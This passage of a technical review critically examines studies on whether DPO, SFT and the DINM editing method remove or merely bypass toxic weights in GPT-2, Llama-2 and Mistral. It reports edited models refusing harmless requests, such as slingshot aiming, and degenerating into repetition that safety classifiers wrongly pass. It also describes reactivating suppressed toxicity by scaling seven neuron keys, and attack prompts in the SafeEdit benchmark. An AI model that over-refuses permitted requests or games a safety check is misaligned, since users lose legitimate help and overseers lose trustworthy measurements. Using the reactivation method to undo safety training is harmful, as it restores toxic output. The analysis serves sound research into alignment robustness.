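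Lee and colleagues ran both models on the 1,199 challenge prompts, generated 20 tokens for each, and found that the toxic neurons' average activations were lower after DPO. Since the keys had hardly changed, the main cause had to be a change in the residual stream that the keys are multiplied with.

The averages hide a lot of variation. In a plot for neuron 770, Lee and colleagues mark activations above 15 as high, so this neuron sometimes fires very strongly. Most toxic neurons are much less active. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 value vectors closest to their own probe had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO. DPO can only bypass a neuron on text where that neuron would otherwise fire.

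### How the offset works

Lee and colleagues call the change in the residual stream an offset. At each layer, they subtract the original model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's, just before the MLP:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{DPO}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{GPT-2}}.$$

If a toxic neuron's key $\mathbf{k}$ is unchanged, its activation goes from $\mathrm{GELU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k})$ to $\mathrm{GELU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k} + \boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{k})$. The neuron fires less when $\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{k}$ is negative, and it stops firing when the sum inside the GELU falls below zero. In the paper's terms, the offset $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has then moved the residual stream out of the neuron's activation region.

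To show this, they plotted residual streams at layer 19 from both models. One axis was the average offset across prompts, and the other was the direction in which the residual streams vary most. After DPO, the points move a similar distance in the same direction for different prompts, and fewer of them activate neuron 770. Plots for layers 12, 13 and 18 show the same pattern. The consistency of the movement is more informative than the movement itself, because the offset axis is the average difference between the two models and some movement along it was inevitable.

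They next looked for the source of the offset in earlier layers. For every value vector before layer 19, they compared the direction DPO had moved it with that of the offset. Contrary to their expectation, many value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, including most of those in the layers just before 19.

The explanation is that GELU gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations. According to Yang and colleagues, 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons have negative average activations on the challenge prompts. A negative activation reverses the direction of what a neuron adds to the residual stream, so when the neuron's value vector moves away from the offset, its contribution moves towards the offset.

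Suppose DPO moves a value vector by 0.001 in the direction opposite to the offset, and the neuron's activation is −0.1. Its contribution then shifts by

$$(-0.1)\times(-0.001) = +0.0001$$

along the offset. This is negligible by itself, but there are 77,824 neurons in the 19 layers that come before layer 19. If 60,000 of them behave in this way, the total shift is 6.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones might be much smaller. If the published norm difference of 0.00001 is the length of each vector's shift, the same calculation gives 0.06, which seems too small to silence a neuron whose activation can exceed 15. In that case, either later layers amplify the shift or most of the offset comes from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by copying only the altered value vectors into the original model and measuring how much of the offset appeared, but they don't report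 doing so.

The opposite movement surprised them, but ordinary gradient descent would produce it. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, so that moving the output along $-\mathbf{g}$ lowers the loss. The output is the sum of all $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$, so the gradient for one value vector is $m_i\mathbf{g}$. A training step of size $\eta$ on a single token changes the vector, and with it the output, by

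$$\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = -\eta\, m_i\,\mathbf{g}, \qquad m_i\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = -\eta\, m_i^2\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Since $m_i^2$ is never negative, every neuron's change pushes the output in the useful direction. When $m_i$ is negative, the value vector has to move in the opposite direction to do this. The derivation does not involve toxicity, so fine-tuning GPT-2 to write about cooking would probably produce the same pattern. The derivation explains how small changes can add up, but it does not show that DPO treats toxic neurons specially.

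An inactive neuron's activation also varies little from one input to another, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. Thousands of altered value vectors with nearly constant activations therefore add almost the same thing to the residual stream every time, much like a bias term, which is a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. In the January version, Lee and colleagues asked whether training only the bias terms could reproduce the effect of DPO, but they left this question out of the conference version.

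### Turning seven keys up

To trigger the toxic vectors again, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by 10 in the fine-tuned model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, almost the same as the original model's 0.453. Perplexity barely changed, from 23.34 to 23.30.

This is strong evidence that DPO hadn't removed the ability to write toxic text. The edit applied a single number to seven of the 98,304 neurons, so it can't have taught the model any insults and must have made more use of what was already there.

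Multiplying a key $\mathbf{k}$ by 10 doesn't change its neuron's activation region. Lee and colleagues define the region as the states $\mathbf{x}$ for which $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}$ is above zero, and the multiplication makes the dot product 10 times as large without changing its sign. The neuron therefore fires about ten times as strongly on text that still activates it. This contradicts their explanation of the result, which is that larger keys have larger activation regions, so the residual stream passes through them again.

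Their formula leaves out a term, however. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the full version, in which each neuron also has an input bias $b$, a fixed number added before GELU. With the key multiplied by a factor $c$ and the bias left alone, the neuron fires when

$$c\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}) + b > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k} > -\frac{b}{c}.$$

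If $b$ is −1 and $c$ is 10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.1, so the region grows. If $b$ is positive, the region shrinks. Scaling the bias along with the key leaves the region unchanged.

In an invented example, the input to one neuron's GELU in the original model is 3 for a vicious insult, 0.8 for a mild grumble and −1 for a weather report. The DPO offset lowers each input by 1. The table shows the resulting activations for a version of the neuron without a bias and a version with a bias of −1. In the version with a bias, the key's dot products are 1 higher, which cancels the bias, so the two versions behave identically until someone scales the key.

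| Text | Original | After DPO | Key ×10, no bias | Key ×10, bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicious insult | 3.00 | 1.95 | 20.00 | 29.00 |
| Mild grumble | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 7.00 |
| Weather report | −0.16 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without a bias, the grumble stays outside the region and the neuron remains inactive, but the negative bias puts the grumble back inside, as Lee and colleagues suppose. Neither version restores the original activations, and the activation for the insult is now seven to ten times what it was before any fine-tuning. If a swear word has a dot product of 0.5 with the value vector, the neuron originally multiplied the word's weight by about 4.5, but at an activation of 20 it multiplies it by about 22,000.

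The real toxic neurons may well have negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues compared five existing replicas of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random weights, and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in all of them. They found 1,253 in one replica. These neurons typically have large negative biases and don't fire on most text, but occasionally fire very strongly. Neuron 770 seems to fire similarly. However, Gurnee and colleagues didn't examine toxic neurons, and their replicas have different weights from the OpenAI model that Lee and colleagues edited. Anyone can download OpenAI's weights, so reading seven bias values from the file would show whether the regions could have grown.

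Lee and colleagues suggest that perplexity stayed level because scaling a key, unlike subtracting a vector, doesn't directly alter the residual stream. But a neuron's output goes straight into the residual stream. A simpler explanation is that toxic neurons seldom fire on Wikipedia articles, so scaling their activations there makes little difference. The edit didn't return perplexity to the original model's 21.7, which suggests that DPO's other changes were still in place.

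### Restoring the mechanism or overpowering it

The similar scores of 0.458 and 0.453 could mean that the edit restored the original mechanism, or that a tenfold boost happened to produce about the same amount of toxicity in a different way. The averages also don't show whether the model is toxic on the same prompts as before, because moderately rude text on many prompts can produce the same average as extremely rude text on fewer.

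One control would be to multiply the same seven keys by 10 in the original GPT-2. If its toxicity rose far above 0.453, the edit would be a general amplifier of toxicity, and the fine-tuned model's close match to that figure would be partly luck. Varying the factor would also help. If multiplying by 5, 10 and 20 all gave a toxicity near 0.45, that would suggest a return to the old behaviour, while a steady climb would suggest amplification. Scaling seven ordinary keys would test whether the effect is specific to toxic neurons.

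Activation patching could test the bypass directly without changing the keys. One would run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and copy the toxic neurons' activations, token by token, from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This would restore their original activations exactly, without the tenfold boost. If toxicity returned to 0.453, bypassing those neurons would account for all of DPO's effect, while a rise to only 0.27 would mean it accounted for about a quarter.

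One could also subtract the offset from the fine-tuned model's residual stream just before a toxic layer. That would show whether the offset matters, but not whether it works by silencing toxic neurons, because the subtraction would also change the input to every other neuron from that layer onwards.

Lee and colleagues ran none of these controls. Yang and colleagues later patched in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model into the original, and attributed about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium to the 256 most toxic neurons. If that estimate is roughly right, returning seven neurons to their original activations shouldn't have restored all of the lost toxicity, so the tenfold scaling must have pushed them well past those levels. The comparison is inexact because the two groups trained separate models and used different toxicity scorers.

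Lee and colleagues also present their result as an explanation of why people can jailbreak aligned models. The result better explains attacks by people who can edit or retrain a model's weights, because they can exploit the toxic vectors that DPO left in place. Jailbreaks use prompts, and the experiment didn't test whether any prompt could reactivate the toxic neurons. GPT-2 medium also wasn't trained to refuse requests, so the experiment concerns toxic language, not compliance with harmful requests.

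### Gates in Llama-2-7B

The conference version repeats the experiment on Llama-2-7B, whose MLP neurons have gates. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same residual stream:

$$m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i)\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{b}_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ are separate weight vectors, and $\sigma$ is a function similar to GELU. The factor $\sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i)$ is the gate. When it is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, however large the other factor, which Lee and colleagues call the linear part.

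DPO cut Llama-2's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and every parameter again had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. Quality suffered more than in GPT-2, with the word-overlap score falling from 0.227 to 0.194 and perplexity rising from 6.1 to 6.6. Lee and colleagues did not find the offsetting shift in earlier value vectors that they had found in GPT-2. They found that both the gate and the linear part had smaller average values for the most toxic vectors after DPO, and they describe the model as using its gates to turn toxic vectors off.

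This describes where the drop shows up more than what causes it. A gate depends on the residual stream and a weight vector, $\mathbf{a}_i$. If the weight vector has hardly changed, the drop could come from a change in the residual stream, which would still be a bypass. It could also come from many tiny changes across the 4,096 entries of $\mathbf{a}_i$ that add up to a noticeable change in the dot product. Lee and colleagues don't separate these possibilities.

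To reactivate the toxic vectors, they either fixed the gates of eight toxic neurons at 1 or multiplied the linear part by 3. The table compares the results with GPT-2's, including the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that each edit undid.

| Model | Toxicity | Reduction undone | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | | 23.34 |
| After DPO, seven keys ×10 | 0.458 | 102% | 23.30 |
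| Llama-2-7B | 0.359 | | 6.095 |
| After DPO | 0.138 | | 6.587 |
| After DPO, eight gates fixed at 1 | 0.217 | 36% | 6.596 |
| After DPO, linear part ×3 | 0.244 | 48% | 6.648 |

Llama-2's toxicity only partly returned. Fixing a gate at 1 doesn't restore its value from before DPO. Suppose DPO lowered a neuron's gate from 0.3 to 0.02 on an insulting text, and the linear part is 2. The neuron's activation fell from 0.6 to 0.04, but fixing the gate at 1 raises it to 2, more than three times the original. If the linear part is −2 on another text, the fixed gate makes the activation −2, and the neuron pushes the output away from toxic words. This may be one reason why the edit achieved less than in GPT-2.

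Multiplying the linear part by 3 avoids this problem because it triples each activation without changing its sign. It is the clearest case of amplification in the study, since it leaves the gates as they were after DPO, but it undid only about half of the toxicity reduction. Perhaps a larger factor would have undone the rest, or most of Llama-2's toxicity reduction lies outside the edited neurons. The result supports the claim that DPO didn't remove the toxic vectors, but it is weaker evidence that bypassing a handful of them explains the improvement.

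### The KL hypothesis

Lee and colleagues attribute the small weight changes to the KL constraint, and suggest that the constraint also spreads them over all layers. They contrast this with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning, which has no KL term. They conjecture that without this term, training can make large changes in a few late layers.

The low learning rate and short training run are a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a typical update moves a weight by about the learning rate, which was one millionth. Over 1,500 updates, a weight that moved in the same direction every time would travel only about 0.0015. With these settings, the weights would probably have stayed close to their starting values under almost any loss function.

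RMSprop's division by typical gradient size may also explain why the changes are so widely spread. The gradient for an inactive neuron's value vector is small because the neuron's activation is small. Plain gradient descent would hardly move that vector, while RMSprop moves it about as far as an active neuron's.

Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher on the same 24,576 pairs and still found cosine similarities of 0.99 for the value vectors. This makes it less likely that the learning rate alone explains the small changes, but it doesn't confirm the KL hypothesis, because they also added a separate KL penalty to the loss. The contrast with Jain and colleagues isn't a clean test either, since the two studies used different models and tasks as well as different losses. A fair test would be to train GPT-2 on the preferred continuations alone, with no KL constraint but the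 same optimiser, learning rate and number of updates, and check whether the changes were still small and spread out.

Lee and colleagues ended by proposing ways to make such training harder to undo. One was to add layers dedicated to suppressing unwanted output. Another was to update only the weights that produce toxic text, in the hope of eliminating the toxic regions instead of bypassing them.

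## Toxic layers in 7B models and an edit meant to erase them (March 2024)

In March 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues published *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, which introduced a method called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). DINM finds the layer where a model's safe and unsafe answers differ most, then retrains a single weight matrix in that layer. Wang and colleagues compared it with SFT and DPO on two models of about seven billion weights each, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They concluded that SFT and DPO hardly change the toxic weights and only alter the activations that reach them, while DINM makes the weights themselves less toxic. This extended Lee and colleagues' claim about DPO to SFT.

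Wang and colleagues note that they use "toxic region" differently from Lee and colleagues, who meant the set of residual-stream states that make a toxic neuron fire. Here it means the second MLP matrix of the chosen layer, whose columns are the value vectors. In Mistral-7B, the region includes all 14,336 of the layer's value vectors, whether or not any of them promotes swear words.

Wang and colleagues also had a different target. They wanted to stop models from complying with harmful requests, so a model passes their tests only if it refuses a dangerous request. Even a polite answer fails.

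### The SafeEdit benchmark

To test their method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit. It has 540 harmful questions, 60 for each of nine categories, including bias, privacy and illegal activity. It also has 48 attack prompts, passages written to get a safety-trained model to answer a question it should refuse. An attack prompt might give the model a character to play or supply the opening words of a helpful answer.

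*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which later re-tested the method, reports that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's questions and safe answers, and that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the unsafe answers. Its two sample questions show how loosely the benchmark relates to toxic language. One asks for offensive remarks about someone's personality, so a compliant answer would be toxic as well as harmful. The other asks how to hack a cash machine, and a compliant answer would be a list of steps in neutral language.

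A classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the defence rate is the percentage of attacks that get a safe answer. For each edited model there are five tests:

- the attack used in the edit
- the same question without an attack prompt
- the same question with a different attack prompt
- a different question with the same attack prompt
- a different question with a different attack prompt

The benchmark also measures general ability through question answering, summarisation and how repetitive the model's text is.

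### One matrix, one example, ten steps

Knowledge editing began as a way to correct single facts in a model without retraining it. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT choose which weights to edit by starting from a named entity, such as the person the fact is about. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, point out that this doesn't suit harmful requests, which usually contain no such entity. Wang and colleagues therefore needed another way to choose where to edit.

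They run the model on a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack and compare the hidden states, meaning the residual stream after each layer. The toxic layer is the one where the two are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \big\|\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{safe}} - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\big\|_2.$$

If the distance were 4 at layer 10, 9 at layer 20 and 15 at layer 32, the formula would give layer 32.

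They then freeze every weight except the second MLP matrix of that layer and train it for ten steps on the one example. The loss has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the attack and $c$ sets the balance between the parts. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ makes the safe answer more probable. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ penalises the model if its predictions on a harmless question differ from those of the original model. DINM also appends a short safety instruction to the prompt.

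$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss applied to a single example. DINM uses the unsafe answer to choose the layer but not to train it, and no term in the loss measures toxicity. If SFT merely bypasses toxic weights while DINM makes them less toxic, the main loss can hardly be the reason, because both methods use the same one. The difference would have to come from training only one matrix, or perhaps from the penalty on drift.

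### Defence rates

All three methods made both models much safer. The table gives the average defence rates.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.96% | 65.93% |
| SFT | 87.53% | 81.30% |
| DPO | 93.70% | 84.20% |
| DINM | 97.12% | 92.20% |

DINM did best on both models, beating DPO by 3.4 points on Mistral and 8.0 on Llama-2. The Llama-2 result is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists DINM at 88.23%, which would cut its lead to 4.0 points.

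Some of the tests also favour DINM. In editing studies, researchers usually edit a model on one harmful request, test it on that request and its variants, and then restore the original weights before the next request. So on several of the five tests, the edited model has just been trained on the safe answer to the question it is asked. Models trained with SFT or DPO lack this advantage unless the developers include the test questions in the training data.

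Attack prompts that the model hasn't trained on give a more even comparison. On these prompts, DPO reached 91.85% on Mistral and DINM 94.48%, a gap of 2.6 points. It is impressive that DINM could match a full round of preference training with ten steps on one example, but a gap this small is weak evidence that the two methods do something fundamentally different to the model.

### Refusing everything, or repeating one word

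A defence rate counts any answer the classifier labels safe, so the edited model could score well by refusing every request or producing gibberish. Wang and colleagues found that DINM somewhat reduced the models' question-answering accuracy and made their text more repetitive, and two later papers reported much worse damage.

Lu and colleagues gave models harmless requests before and after the edit and scored how similar the two answers were. A score near 100 means the answers were almost the same. The researchers also measured fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself.

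| Model edited with DINM | Similarity to original answers | Fluency before | Fluency after | Question answering before | Question answering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.92 | 7.89 | 1.20 | 64.83 | 62.98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.55 | 7.66 | 3.43 | 55.15 | 53.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 66.16 | 7.41 | 6.69 | 59.18 | 59.57 |

The two Llama models answered harmless requests very differently after the edit. Lu and colleagues call this over-editing and give the example of an edited model that declines to explain how to aim better with a slingshot. Question-answering scores hardly changed, so they did not reveal the problem. A simpler editing method called FT-L did far less damage, with similarity scores of 64.65, 76.01 and 95.40 on the same three models.

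Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for DINM's weaknesses. Their defence scores for DINM on Llama-2 are identical to those Wang and colleagues had published, which suggests that they copied the scores instead of rerunning the test. But the similarity measure was new, so the similarity results must come from their own experiments.

The gradient calculation for DPO in GPT-2 also shows why an edit like this might spread to harmless requests. A training step on one token of the attack changes each value vector by $-\eta\, m_i\,\mathbf{g}$. If the same neurons have activations $m'_i$ on some other text, the layer's output on that text changes by

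$$\sum_i m'_i\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_i m_i\,m'_i\Big)\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The change is always along $\mathbf{g}$, and the other text affects only its size and sign. Suppose the sum in brackets is 10 for the attack and 6 for the slingshot question. The slingshot question is then pushed towards a refusal 60% as strongly as the attack. The penalty on drift should counteract this, but it covers only the harmless question chosen for the edit. An edit that takes ten steps over many tokens, with a more complicated optimiser, won't follow the formula exactly, but the same tendency should remain.

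Dong and colleagues found a different failure when they edited six models with DINM and counted the unsafe and severely repetitive answers to 50 attacks. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, unsafe answers had nearly disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B (a later model from Mistral-7B's developer) produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the word "Car" over and over. A safety classifier will usually accept such an answer because it contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification.

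That learning rate is 50 times the one Wang and colleagues used for Mistral, so this result doesn't show that their edited Mistral was equally broken. Dong and colleagues also tried lower rates, down to the original 0.00001, with between one and 15 steps. On Mistral, the lower rates reduced unsafe answers only gradually and then stopped helping, while repetition increased. They conclude that smaller learning rates don't achieve meaningful detoxification, which is hard to reconcile with a defence rate of 97%. The two groups used different safety classifiers, and Dong and colleagues had only 50 test items. Either could account for part of the disagreement.

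The best settings also varied widely between models. Dong and colleagues chose settings to minimise unsafe and repetitive answers together, which meant two steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 for Mistral-7B and 13 steps at ten times that rate for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. A developer would therefore have to tune the edit for each model and check its output for repetition.

On Qwen2-7B, DINM reduced unsafe answers to 100 English attacks from 84 to 7 according to the classifier, and from 88 to 3 according to human annotators, without noticeable repetition. An edit made in English also protected the model in Chinese, where the annotators found 2 unsafe answers out of 100, compared with 90 before any editing. These tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the edited model also refuses harmless ones.

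A developer using DINM might also make several edits to one model. Dong and colleagues applied ten in a row, testing the model on all ten attacks after each edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive, and Ministral-8B gave more unsafe answers, apparently because the edits interfered with one another. Qwen2-7B also got worse, but only after more than eight edits. They tested a single random order of edits, so the number at which a model breaks down could vary. Still, if each edit had cleanly erased some toxicity, a few more should have done little harm.

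### Why the formula gives the last layer

For Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues' formula gave the last of the model's 32 layers in all 1,350 test cases. The cases covered nine categories of harm and dozens of attack prompts, so one would expect some variation if the formula were finding the weights responsible for each harmful answer.

A simpler explanation is that the residual stream gets longer as it passes through the network. Each layer adds a vector to it, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes the growth to this repeated addition. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length after $L$ layers is

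$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}_L\|^2 = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{u}_\ell\|^2 = L,$$

where $\mathbf{u}_\ell$ is the vector from layer $\ell$. The length then grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$, so it doubles between layer 8 and layer 32. Real layers aren't independent and don't all add vectors of the same length. Measured growth in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) was a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, over the layers studied.

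Longer vectors can be further apart even when they point in more similar directions. If the safe and unsafe states both have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between them is

$$d = 2r\sin(\theta/2).$$

For example, two states of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart. If their length grows to 40 at a later layer and the angle shrinks to 20 degrees, they are 13.9 apart. The formula would pick the later layer, although the states for the two answers point in more similar directions there.

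The distance is also cumulative. The state after layer 32 includes whatever the first 31 layers added, so a large distance there may come almost entirely from earlier layers. If the distance is 14.9 after layer 31 and 15.0 after layer 32, the formula selects layer 32, even though that layer added only 0.1.

However, growth in length may not be the whole explanation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much each layer changes the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The layers in the second half changed it much less than earlier ones, except for the last few. If Mistral behaves similarly, its last layer may do a lot to separate the two answers. But the last few layers prepare the model's choice of the next token, so they would presumably separate any two answers that use different words, not just a safe one from an unsafe one.

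A simple test would be to apply the formula to two harmless answers, such as recipes for soup and bread. If it again gave the last layer every time, the result would have nothing to do with toxicity. One could also divide each distance by the length of the vectors, or compare only what each layer adds. I expect either measure to give the last layer less often, but nobody seems to have published such a test for Mistral.

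Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the choice of layer matters. When they edited layer 1 instead of the layer given by the formula, the defence rate was only 67.88%. But layer 1 is an extreme choice. Editing layer 15 gave 76.73% and editing layer 31 gave 77.57%, so moving the edit from the middle of the network to the end changed the rate by less than one point. With the appended safety instruction and no edit, the rate was 71.64%, so much of the protection comes from the prompt. This rate was also higher than with the layer 1 edit, which suggests that changing such an early layer did more harm than good.

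The full method's average defence rates are higher than any of these figures, and the formula may be part of the reason. A fairer test would compare the layer it selects with one chosen at random from the later half of the network.

*On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* instead traces toxic output to the early MLP layers of GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2. Editing those layers reduced toxic generation from 62.86% to 28.61% but raised perplexity from 78.18 to 106.06. The study used an older model and looked at toxic language produced in response to innocent-looking prompts, so its result doesn't directly contradict the one from the 7B models. But together with Lee and colleagues' toxic vectors, which were mostly in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 medium, the two results make it unlikely that toxicity has a single location that every method will find.

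### Zero activation shift

Wang and colleagues based their claim about bypassing on two measurements. They measured the region's toxicity by training a linear probe on labelled online comments, as Lee and colleagues had, and applying it to the region's weights. They measured the activation shift by comparing the activations that enter the region before and after each treatment.

SFT and DPO shifted the activations but left the region's toxicity almost unchanged. DINM reduced the region's toxicity by 2.72% without shifting the activations. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that SFT and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM removes toxicity from it.

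Wang and colleagues would have measured the same shift of zero after any edit to that matrix, even if they had filled it with random numbers or trained it to make the model more harmful. The activations entering the region depend on the text, all the earlier layers, and the attention block and first part of the MLP in the same layer. DINM freezes all the weights involved, so the same text produces exactly the same activations as before.

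The shift in activations under SFT and DPO is almost as uninformative, because any training that changes earlier layers will alter the activations that reach a later one. Fine-tuning Mistral on legal contracts would shift them too, but that would not be evidence that the model had learned to bypass a toxic region. To show a bypass, Wang and colleagues would have needed to show that the shift causes the refusals, for example by activation patching.

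The low change in toxicity for SFT and DPO has a similar problem, because Wang and colleagues measured it in only one matrix. DINM makes all its changes there, while SFT and DPO can spread theirs across the network, so each matrix might change very little even if the combined effect were large. Measuring one matrix would miss any changes SFT made in the 31 other layers, even to weights that matter more for harmful compliance.

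The probe is also a doubtful measure of what the benchmark tests. It learned to recognise rude comments, while the benchmark mostly contains dangerous requests that a model could answer politely. Perspective had missed most of Qi and colleagues' harmful answers. A probe trained on similar comments would presumably miss such answers too, so it might not flag weights that help a model explain how to hack a cash machine.

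The size of the effect suggests the same. DPO eliminated 88% of Mistral's unsafe answers and 54% of Llama-2's while hardly changing the region's measured toxicity. DINM eliminated 94% and 77% (the higher of its two Llama-2 figures) while reducing measured toxicity by 2.72%. If the probe had measured the cause of harmful compliance, such a large change in behaviour would probably have come with a much larger reduction. There is also no comparison with a random edit of the same size, which might have changed the measured toxicity by a similar amount.

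Apart from the effect of the appended instruction, DINM's whole effect must come from the edited weights, which retain 97% of their measured toxicity. The edit most likely trains the layer to promote the words of a refusal. The loss rewards this, and it would explain why edited models also refuse harmless requests. In Mistral, where the edit is in the last layer, it can raise the scores of words like "sorry" almost directly.

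If so, DINM is closer to suppression than to removal. It edits one matrix of about 59 million weights, less than 1% of Mistral's total, and leaves in place everything the model learned about crime or weapons in its other layers. Wang and colleagues describe the edit as permanent, but SFT and DPO also change the weights permanently. The edit took ten steps, and reversing it might take about as few, but they didn't run a relearning test.

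Wang and colleagues summarised their findings fairly cautiously. They write in the abstract that SFT and DPO "may merely suppress" the activations of toxic parameters, and that DINM reduces the toxicity of those parameters only "to a certain extent". They tested only two models and acknowledged the harm to general ability.

Later papers have been less careful. *Precision Knowledge Editing* (2024) presents SFT and DPO simply as methods that suppress toxic activations, and says that DINM's permanent changes make it highly effective against attacks. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the word "may", but says that Wang and colleagues' analysis "demonstrates" the difference and that DINM mitigates toxicity "to a greater extent". Dong and colleagues and Lu and colleagues tested how edited models behave, not whether SFT and DPO work by bypassing toxic weights.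 For SFT in particular, the claim still rests on an activation shift that almost any fine-tuning would produce.

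## What safety fine-tuning changes in chat models (2024)

Developers use SFT and DPO to teach chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and the same methods make GPT-2 less toxic. In GPT-2, DPO left the toxic vectors in place and bypassed them. If refusal training works in a similar way, a chat model should still be able to answer the requests it refuses. Four studies from 2024 provide relevant evidence, although they measured refusal and harmful compliance, not toxic language.

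### A small change that responds to unsafe requests

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used an artificial language so they could control exactly what counted as unsafe. Each input combines two operations with a string of symbols, much as "design a bomb" combines an action with an object. Most operations are safe with some strings and unsafe with others. The researchers trained a transformer with about three million weights to carry out the operations, then to answer unsafe combinations with a null symbol, the equivalent of a refusal. For the second stage they compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning makes the wanted answer more probable and the unwanted one less probable.

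| Method | Learning rate | Null symbol on unsafe inputs | Instructions followed on unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 51.6% |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 100.0% | 72.8% |
| DPO | 0.0001 | 99.6% | 11.8% |
| DPO | 0.00001 | 100.0% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 5.0% |
| Unlearning | 0.00001 | 99.9% | 31.2% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe what the model writes on its own. This is probably because the model predicts each symbol after seeing the correct earlier ones. The last column would then measure how well it continues an unsafe answer that someone else has started. If so, SFT taught the model to begin with a refusal but left much of the unsafe behaviour easy to elicit. DPO suppressed that behaviour more strongly, though the comparison doesn't include a relearning test.

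Jain and colleagues also examined the first MLP matrix, $W$, in the last two layers. Its rows are the neurons' key vectors, so $W\mathbf{x}$ lists the dot products that determine how strongly each neuron fires. If safety training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the list becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + \Delta W\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The added term was close to zero for safe inputs and larger for unsafe ones, especially after DPO or with the higher learning rate.

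The added term also tends to produce patterns across the neurons that $W$ alone can't produce. Suppose a layer has three neurons with the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the third dot product is always the sum of the first two. An unsafe input of (0, 2) gives 0, 2 and 2. If training adds 1, 1 and −1, the neurons receive 1, 3 and 1, which no input could have produced before. Later layers can use this pattern to trigger a refusal.

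Jain and colleagues describe safety training as moving unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights. Their measurements concern the left null space, which is the set of output directions that the weight matrix couldn't produce before safety training. "Null space" alone normally means the inputs that a matrix maps to zero.

Most directions lie largely in the left null space by chance. The toy matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs cover at most a quarter of the dimensions. A random direction would have about 75% of its squared length in the left null space, giving it a score of $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. The result is still informative because ordinary instruction training scored lower than safety training in the toy model.

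For Llama-2-7B, whose matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008, a random direction would score about 0.79. The researchers had no ordinary fine-tuning of this model to compare with, because Meta released only the base model and the finished chat model. The weight difference between those two also includes everything Llama-2 learned about following instructions.

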